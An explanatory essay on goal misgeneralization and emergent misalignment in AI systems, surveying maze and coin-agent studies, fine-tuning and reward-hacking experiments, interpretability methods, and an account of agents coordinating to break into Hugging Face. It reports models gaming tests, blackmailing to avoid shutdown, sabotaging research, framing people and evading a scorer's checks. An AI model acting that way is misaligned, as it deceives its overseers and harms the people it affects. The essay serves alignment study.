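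When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the new agents missed far fewer coins in the test. Shah and colleagues kept the coin within the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere. These results show that such a network can learn to find coins in unfamiliar places, but we can't infer the original agent's goal from them.

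The results with the moved coin were evidence against the goal "get the coin" but not against "go to the wall". To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

They also looked at a second output of the same network. One part of the network, the *actor*, chooses moves. Another part, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come, and the training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. On 950 pictures from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the passable wall, the estimate peaked when the character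 was just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there.

The critic assigns high value to reaching the wall, while the actor tends to move right. A researcher looking for a counterpart to PlaNet's reward predictor in the coin agent would probably pick the critic, and would then predict the wrong behaviour. Once training ends, the critic no longer affects the agent's moves, so the actor is the better guide to what the agent will do. If training resumed, the critic would matter again, because its estimates would help determine which moves are strengthened. The agent may not have a single goal that both parts share.

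Even the actor's goal still fits more than one description. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, notes in a footnote that "always travel to the right" and "go to the end of the level" do equally well in training. They would lead to different behavior in a level that ended somewhere other than the right-hand edge. Each further test can rule out some of the possible descriptions, but only ones that somebody has already thought of.

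### Keys, shields and trees

The proxy in the coin levels predicted the reward perfectly during training, but agents can also learn imperfect proxies. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right-hand corner. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

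Another experiment used mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened. This is hard to explain by saying that the agent wanted to open chests and wrongly expected more of them.

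Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each monster, and a shield destroys the next monster that touches it. The researchers trained some agents on attempts of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested them on attempts of 200 steps. Later in these longer attempts, the monsters were often gone, but the agents kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

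The agents trained on 25 steps had earned points for apples but never for shields, so the rewards alone distinguished the two. Even so, the agents' behaviour fell somewhere between "collect shields when there are monsters" and "always collect shields". Anyone who thinks dispositions settle the goal would have to say that the agents valued shields to some degree, rather than choosing one of the two descriptions.

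In a third grid, the agent never stopped learning. It earned points for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As the agent became more skilled, it cut down nearly all of them, earned almost nothing for a long time, and eventually learned to leave some standing. In this version, an empty grid had a one-in-a-million chance at each step of growing a new tree. When Shah and colleagues set that chance to zero, the trees died out for good and the agent could never recover. Up to the first disaster, the agents in the two versions could have had practically the same experience. If later corrections settled what an earlier goal had been, the two agents could have had different goals even then, because of a one-in-a-million chance that had not yet affected either of them.

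### A guide who is always wrong

Shah and colleagues designed those grids to produce the failure, but found one case in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with each attempt, and it gains points for the right sphere and loses them for a wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, it followed that partner too, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

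This agent's inputs included its own reward, yet it kept going as its losses mounted. On Butlin's account of how reinforcement learning gives a system a goal, the goal could have been the points themselves. The experiment counts against that reading, at least if dispositions settle the goal, since an agent pursuing points should have tried something else when its inputs showed them falling. This isn't decisive, because the agent may not have learned to explore while a partner was present. By contrast, when the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

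The failure does not require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating a sum. Each sum had two unknown quantities that the model had to ask about, so every example included at least one question. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

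### Why training favours one goal

Both definitions explain how a system can end up with the wrong goal, but not when it will. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* likewise proves only that an agent may pursue the wrong goal when two goals are equally good in training. Which goal the agent learns depends on *inductive bias*, a learning process's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit its experience equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, or *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves them more often.

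The forum post offers a geometrical reason to expect simplicity. In a network with only three weights, each setting of the weights is a point in space. If a goal requires one weight to have a particular value, the settings that achieve it form a flat surface. If it requires two, they form a line. A training process that moves through the space is more likely to run into the surface than into the line. The post reports no experiments, and one commenter suspected that the order in which a network learns things matters more.

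Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turn this kind of idea into a theorem about an idealized learner. They measure a policy's complexity by a number λ, which is low if many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. A policy's *regret* is how far its reward falls short of the best possible. Suppose a complex policy has λ higher by δλ and regret lower by δG than a simple one. After n attempts, the learner still prefers the simple policy as long as, roughly,

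δλ > (n / log n) δG.

In a made-up example, the better policy is 10 units more complex than the simpler one and earns 0.1 more reward per attempt. It overtakes the simpler policy after about 650 attempts. If it earns only 0.01 more, it takes about 9,100. If both policies earn exactly the same reward, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in training, the simpler policy stays ahead however long training lasts.

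To see whether this happens in real training, Elliott and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was in the top left corner in about 40% of attempts and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that did not lengthen the trip. Finally it went straight to the cheese. These changes were fairly sudden, and the estimated complexity rose with each one, averaging 28, then 126, then 329 across 25 runs. If a developer had stopped training in the middle stage, the agent would have seemed to have the corner as its goal.

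It is hard to assign the mouse a single goal at that middle stage, because it responds to the cheese only when doing so does not take it out of its way to the corner. The coin agent's slight pull towards coins, if it existed, could have been similar. Fodor's complaint about the end of learning also has a practical form here, since the choice of when to stop training determined which goal the mouse appeared to have. Elliott and colleagues do not claim a full theory of inductive bias. How closely ordinary training follows their idealized learner remains an open problem, and because the simple policies were also learned first, their runs do not separate the effect of simplicity from that of the order of learning.

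The evidence about density is thinner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent in the chest mazes may have gone for keys because collecting them was a denser goal than opening chests, but they did not test this by varying density alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge that climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching a key. Its reward came from a learned model that gave credit for being close to success, so the agent could collect reward indefinitely by staying on the ladder. That reward was faulty, whereas the agent in the chest mazes was never rewarded for collecting keys.

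Earlier training on other data can also cause bias. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model moving through a grid reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. But objects that looked like goals but had no use also influenced its route. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate things like keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt.

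### One gem and a thousand agents

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several *random seeds*, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. If agents trained with different seeds all move to the right, we can attribute this to the training set-up and the network's design rather than to luck.

One of their results has since been tested on a much larger scale. They had trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This suggested that it had learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

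Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the agent often could not see the line because the game shrinks each picture before passing it to the network. This erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents. The first hundred differed only in their random seeds. Most of them still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem.

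The explanation seems to lie in how the network receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A network can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. Against a black background, a red line does not appear in the green grid, so an agent that relies on green will find the yellow gem and miss the red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a choice between red and green lines on black, those with a preference split about evenly. An agent's preference between red and green accounted for roughly 56% of the variation in how strongly agents favoured the yellow gem over the red line.

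People's description of the agent, "it wants yellow things", may therefore refer to something the agent was not tracking. The colour grids do not explain every result. Agents that learned to reach a red line on black could detect it in only one grid, yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for this. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at mazes.

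Training rewarded all of the first hundred agents for reaching a yellow line. If the rewarded outcome determines the goal, they all have the goal of reaching the line and fail at it in different ways. If an agent's dispositions determine its goal, they finished training with different goals. The differences between seeds show that the reward and the kind of maze were not enough to determine how the agents would behave, but they don't show that any single agent's goal was unsettled, because each network's responses were already fixed when training ended.

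If agents trained from different random seeds all go right when the coin is moved, this can show that training reliably produced that disposition, and that moving the coin revealed it rather than created it. But the agents' behavior would still fit both "travel right" and "go to the end of the level", however many agents were tested.

### Predicting an agent's preferences

If inductive bias is regular enough, researchers should be able to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its training. Brown and Young (2026) tried this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with maze agents that learned to reach one coloured shape, such as a red cross, and in most cases then learned to reach a second. They tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first. Some of the objects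 had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

They asked whether each object could have a score such that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An object that scores 2 points more than another, for example, should win about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the others. The agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so they could easily have behaved erratically. The predictability of their choices supports the view that describing them as having preferences captures something real about them. But the preferences come in degrees. An agent trained on red crosses may favour anything cross-shaped and, less strongly, anything red, and there is no obvious reason to call either one its goal.

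Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the gem experiment had suggested. Agents also tended to keep valuing what they had learned to value in the first stage of training throughout the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a value and assuming that training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, where that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

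| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond in total | Red cross in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

In the third row, the agent already values red when it starts training on red crosses, so it has less to gain from learning about crosses. It ends up preferring red diamonds, although its most recent training rewarded only red crosses. Reversing the order of training reverses the preference. A developer who assumed that only the latest round of training mattered would predict the wrong choice in both cases.

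Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 adjustable numbers to 298 agents, each with a network of 4.8 million weights. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a smaller effect overall than the table might suggest. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results provide little information about the kind of variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

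The model predicts an agent's dispositions from its training history, together with which features the network learns easily and what it had already learned. A historical theorist might welcome the finding that training history predicts what an agent will pursue, but the model makes these predictions without identifying what the reward was for. If an agent had been rewarded only for choosing crosses but was disposed to choose diamonds, historical and dispositional theorists would still disagree about which was its goal.

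### Choosing levels that tell the goals apart

Developers can also try to prevent the failure by changing which levels an agent trains on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary, a second program that searches for levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. If a mouse always runs to the corner, these will be levels with the cheese somewhere else. Training on them penalizes the mouse for ignoring the cheese, and developers don't have to identify the proxy in advance.

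This provably works under ideal conditions. If a policy's worst average shortfall across all possible mixtures of levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward in deployment is also within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, that deployment includes only kinds of level the adversary can produce, and that the reward is correct even in the unusual levels.

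In practice the adversaries helped, but not in every case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games modelled on the earlier experiments. With ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents in two of the games pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated it from the true goal. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked for the coin agent is therefore not a general threshold. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of the adversary prevented the failure when only 1% of levels separated the proxy from the true goal. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best score an agent could get was wrong.

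An adversary can only use levels that it can find or make. If the cheese is in the corner in every training level and the adversary cannot move it, no search will find a level that penalizes running to the corner. Inductive bias then determines which goal the agent learns, as it does in ordinary training.

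## Language models that learn the same behaviour but generalize differently

A maze agent starts training with random weights, but a language model has usually been trained on a vast amount of text before a new round of training begins. What it learned from that text may affect what it learns next. Researchers can study this by training copies of one model to give the same kind of answer, but with a different kind of request for each copy. If the copies later behave differently in unrelated situations, they must have learned more than the answers.

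### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, the user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

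The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that it said it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

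Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither copy showed the same effect. The teaching version is the more informative control because its examples contain the same kind of flawed code as the original examples and differ only in the user's reason for wanting it. So the original model must have learned something about how its answers related to the requests, perhaps that it deceives the people it works for. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, the largest increase was in deception, at 23 percentage points.

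*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the teaching request removed most of the effect in the original experiment, but not all of it. It cites a study of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) in which the teaching version was still significantly more misaligned than the untrained model, though less so than the version without an excuse. In the paper's own tests, neither version was consistently more misaligned than the other.

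Unlike the identical coin agents in the two imaginary laboratories, the fine-tuned copies have different weights and different dispositions, because the requests were part of their training data. Someone who thinks that dispositions settle a system's goal can say that the copies have different goals, and so can someone who thinks that training history does. The experiment therefore cannot be used to choose between those theories, but it does show that something besides the answers a model learned to give affects its later behaviour.

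### When the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became more misaligned on both seeds, and three others did so on only one. The differences could be large when they appeared. One model was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

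They also saved copies of each model during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned to write insecure code as well by step 8 of 40 as it did at the end, but it was not yet detectably more misaligned than its twin trained on secure code. By the end of the run, it scored 4.4 points worse than the twin on a ten-point scale. So two copies from a single run can be equally good at the trained task and behave very differently elsewhere. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task before the problem appeared, and developers could often have avoided it by stopping early.

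Inductive bias may also explain the spread. *Follow the Gradient* describes research arguing that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable solution than learning to misbehave only in code, and fits the training examples better. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites studies that trace the effect to internal features associated with particular kinds of character. On this account, the model has already learned from its earlier training text what sort of person slips flaws into other people's code, and fine-tuning makes it write more like that person in general.

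Another possibility is that the model partly forgets its earlier safety training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that this forgetting may be confounded with the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, perhaps because they had more to forget, but warn that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because training on secure code gives a model just as much opportunity to forget.

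*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the phenomenon. Its experiments also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, and at first a handful of good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. With lengths equalized, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. If a feature as superficial as response length can change the result, it is risky to infer a lasting change of aims from one set of answers.

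### Permission to cheat

The insecure-code models learned by imitating examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on coding tasks that allowed *reward hacking*, which means getting the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes the results. Models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be better aligned than they were. But when the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still learned to hack without becoming broadly misaligned.

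Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with a smaller open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. They mentioned these loopholes in every prompt, and in some runs they added a statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". With or without that statement, models that learned to hack ended up hacking nearly all the time.

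The researchers then put the models in different situations. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, which gives it an opportunity to frame someone for an invented violation. Across all the tests, models that had learned to hack without permission were more misaligned than models that had never learned to hack, while those that had learned to hack with permission scored about the same as the models that had never learned. The technique may not work everywhere, since Jose and Stastny cite a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit.

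A possible explanation is that permission to hack makes two goals lead to the same behaviour in training. If hacking isn't permitted, a model that cares about what its developers want has a reason not to hack, so rewarding hacks pushes the model away from caring. A model with permission can hack and still do what the developers want, so rewarding hacks doesn't have to weaken that tendency, just as training on levels with the coin at the end doesn't push an agent to stop looking for coins.

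Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission earlier and in a different form. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Individual runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an association between hacking and bad behaviour that the model already had from its original training.

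Documents could create a new association more easily. Learning to hack did not normally change how often the model judged ethical questions by consequences. The researchers trained another copy on documents describing reward hackers as people who reason this way, then gave it the same reinforcement learning. Afterwards, this copy reasoned this way much more often, although the documents alone had made little difference. This is good evidence that earlier training can change what a model learns from the same reward. Brown and Young found a similar effect of earlier training in their maze agents.

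### Refusals with reasons

The AI company Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem with its Claude models. In tests using fictional scenarios, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4.

Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in all of which the assistant declined to do anything wrong, reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about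 3%. Some of the comparisons were repeated with equal numbers of examples and gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

For a language model, though, the explanation is also part of the trained behaviour, and the two sets of examples show the same decision with different text. The experiment shows that the decision alone is a poor description of what training taught, but it would be wrong to conclude that one model learned a rule while the other learned a reason separate from the words.

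In another kind of example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice but has no decision of its own to make. Training on 3 million tokens (the small pieces into which a model divides text) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

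Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one comparison, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on documents like these lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on examples resembling the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate audits covering a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Other differences between the two models may explain part of this gap. Still, a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought them about equally safe.

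The successes of *Teaching Claude Why* do not mean that the general problem is solved. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with smaller Claude models and do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack when its training rewards hacking. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

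### New goals or new tendencies

One reading of these experiments is that training fixes more than the behaviour it rewards, because its effects also depend on the context and the model's earlier training. This is well supported as a claim about causes, but it is less clear that it helps a historical theory of content. On Papineau's account, a learned desire is for whatever counted as a reward, which in Jose and Stastny's experiment was passing the tests, whether or not the prompt gave permission. If the models have desires at all, the theory seems to imply that both desire to pass tests, and it does not explain why only one kind of training made them more willing to frame a colleague.

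The scoring program never checked whether the model had permission. This counts against a historical theorist who might reply that the reward was for "passing the tests with permission" in some runs and "passing the tests without permission" in others. As in the example of the coin and the wall, the prompt was present at every reward, but the reward didn't depend on it.

The insecure-code results better fit the other reading, that training changed the models' dispositions without giving them any definite new goal. A model that gives misaligned answers to 6% of a list of questions still answers most of them acceptably, and a single alarming reply about ruling the world is not an attempt to do so. Butlin's account of goals also supports this reading, because the model's answers during this kind of fine-tuning do not affect what it sees next. GPT-4o might have had goals from other rounds of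 training, but imitating insecure code would not have given it one.

The misbehaviour can also depend heavily on the setting. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but misalignment returned on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the earlier coding examples. The model may have kept a harmful goal and hidden it, but it could equally have a tendency that coding prompts trigger and ordinary prompts do not.

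Kutasov and colleagues explain the behaviour by something between a goal and a mere tendency. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. In one version of the sabotage test, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If their explanation is right, the goal may belong to a character the model is portraying, much as in Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session creates a separate agent. The frozen weights would enable the model to portray several characters, and the prompt would help determine which one appears.

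The case that a model has a goal is stronger when the model takes several steps that make sense only as ways of achieving something. A model that frames a colleague to expand its own programme does this, although the test gives it both the incentive and the means. An agent that works for days towards a result may therefore have a goal even if a chat model that makes occasional threats does not.

### A motive assigned afterwards

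In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The news site The Decoder reported OpenAI's early explanation that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the test. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, concluded instead that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

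The best evidence for this is that the agents no longer needed the answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. Many were already confident their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly. Knowing how the scorer worked would help them get around this check, whereas another copy of the answer would not. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

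In fact, OpenAI had not included the check in its version of the test. METR's explanation therefore attributes a false belief to the agents, just as an observer might attribute one to the coin agent to defend the idea that it wants coins. But METR had separate evidence for the belief. The agents discussed the check at length in their written reasoning, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer in case the scorer noticed. There is no comparable evidence that the coin agent believes coins are always on the right.

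METR also had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The system found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate. An agent might look for the same record of an earlier attempt either to copy its solution or to see what the scorer had accepted.

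Learning about the scorer was presumably a means to some other goal, but it is harder to say which one. Wanting to pass their own task explains much of what the agents did, but some tried to get information for the others even though this could ruin their own attempt. Several of these agents thought their chances were already spoiled, so they may have had little to lose. Others wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training. The goals "pass the test", "get a high score for the group" and "do what the other agents ask" would have led to much the same behaviour for most of that week.

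The investigation could not settle which of these descriptions was best. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the enormous transcripts, and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail. The model they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack.

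They also could not experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. With access, they could have told new copies exactly how the scorer worked and checked whether the copies still tried to break in. They could also have given some copies a task that was already complete and checked whether those copies kept helping the others.

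## What labels on a network's internals can settle

METR's investigators could not experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but researchers who have a network's weights can record every number it computes and change any of those numbers while it runs. They describe what the numbers represent by attaching an *interpretability label*, such as "coin detector", to a part of the network or a pattern of activity in it. If a label correctly described the coin agent's goal, researchers could learn that goal without moving the coin. Whether a label can describe the goal correctly depends on how the researchers arrived at it.

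### How researchers arrive at a label

A *probe* is a small program that learns to predict some property of a network's input from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as they process that input. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 pictures from the coin agent's training levels, 400 of which show the coin. They train a probe to predict from the activations whether a picture shows the coin, and it is right about 978 of them. Then they train a second probe to detect the end wall. The wall is in view in the same 400 pictures, so the second probe learns from exactly the same data and gets the same score. Testing both probes on new pictures from the same kind of level will not reveal a difference between them.

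A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things researchers mean when they say a state represents something. The state may carry information about it, it may carry that information in a form that other parts of the system could use, or the system may actually use it. Probes test only for the first two. If carrying information were enough, a single cell in the visual cortex could represent an edge in an image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture at once. It would also be impossible for a state to represent something wrongly. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side, even though their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

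*Attribution maps* show how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made them for an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. They took a few thousand images from the agent's own play and broke down one layer's activity into a small number of recurring patterns. They labelled each pattern by hand after looking at the parts of the screen where it was strongest, using labels such as "coin" or, less confidently, "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The maps showed how much each pattern raised or lowered the critic's estimate of success. But the coin was always at the end of these levels, so a pattern that responded to the coin would have been strongest in much the same parts of the screen, and raised the estimate at the same moments, as one that responded to the end of the level.

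For language models, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. There are usually too many patterns to label by hand, so researchers show another language model passages where a pattern was strongly active and ask it to describe the pattern. They can then score the description by how well it predicts the pattern's activity in other passages. If the helpful answers in those passages are also the ones that pleased the user, "helpful answers" and "answers that please the user" will get the same score.

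Researchers can also *intervene*, which means changing something inside the network and seeing how its behaviour changes. Hilton and colleagues edited their agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, then tested it on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws ended 12.76% of its attempts, up from 0.37% before the edit, while other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the pattern to avoid buzzsaws. The original agent failed 32.2% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so it had other ways of detecting them too. But researchers can't tell a coin pattern from a wall pattern by intervening on ordinary coin levels either. If switching off a pattern makes the agent stop short of the end, the agent may have lost track of either the coin or the wall.

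### Labels that changed with the data

A convincing label for a unit in a network can depend on the data used to choose it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT, an early language model. For one unit, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were all questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

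Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators separately examine the ten sentences that activated each unit most strongly. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 units, but for only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. But the units averaged 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text, and arbitrary mixtures of units showed patterns about as often as single units did, in 27 of 33 cases. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the model places sentences on similar topics close together, and each collection in its own region. The most extreme sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the model uses that direction to represent anything.

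In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the last opening bracket that still lacks a partner. They then replaced part of each model's internal activity with a simpler version, as researchers often do to visualize what a network is doing. One simplified version kept only four dimensions of the activity and made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original models remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with them.

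Another simplification made the model attend to just one earlier bracket at a time. It closely matched the original model except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better. So both simplifications fitted the model on familiar data, but one underestimated the model's performance on new data and the other overestimated it. Someone with only the familiar data could have accepted either as the explanation of how the model worked.

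The difficulty remains in larger models because they have more possible accidental correlations. According to Landau and Keren, many of the reported similarities between different models' representations disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for these correlations in a 2026 paper, although some more local similarities remained.

The coin agent is another example. The researchers who moved the coin applied the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* to their new levels. In the ordinary levels, one pattern had clearly picked out coins. In the new levels, coins appeared in several patterns, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. The researchers also put the agent from the earlier study into the new levels, and it ran past the coins too. Anyone who had concluded from the "coin" label and its positive attribution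 that this agent wanted coins would have wrongly predicted its behaviour there. Because the researchers recomputed the patterns for the new levels, it is unclear whether the old coin pattern had stopped responding to coins or still responded but no longer affected the estimate.

### Steering a mouse with imaginary cheese

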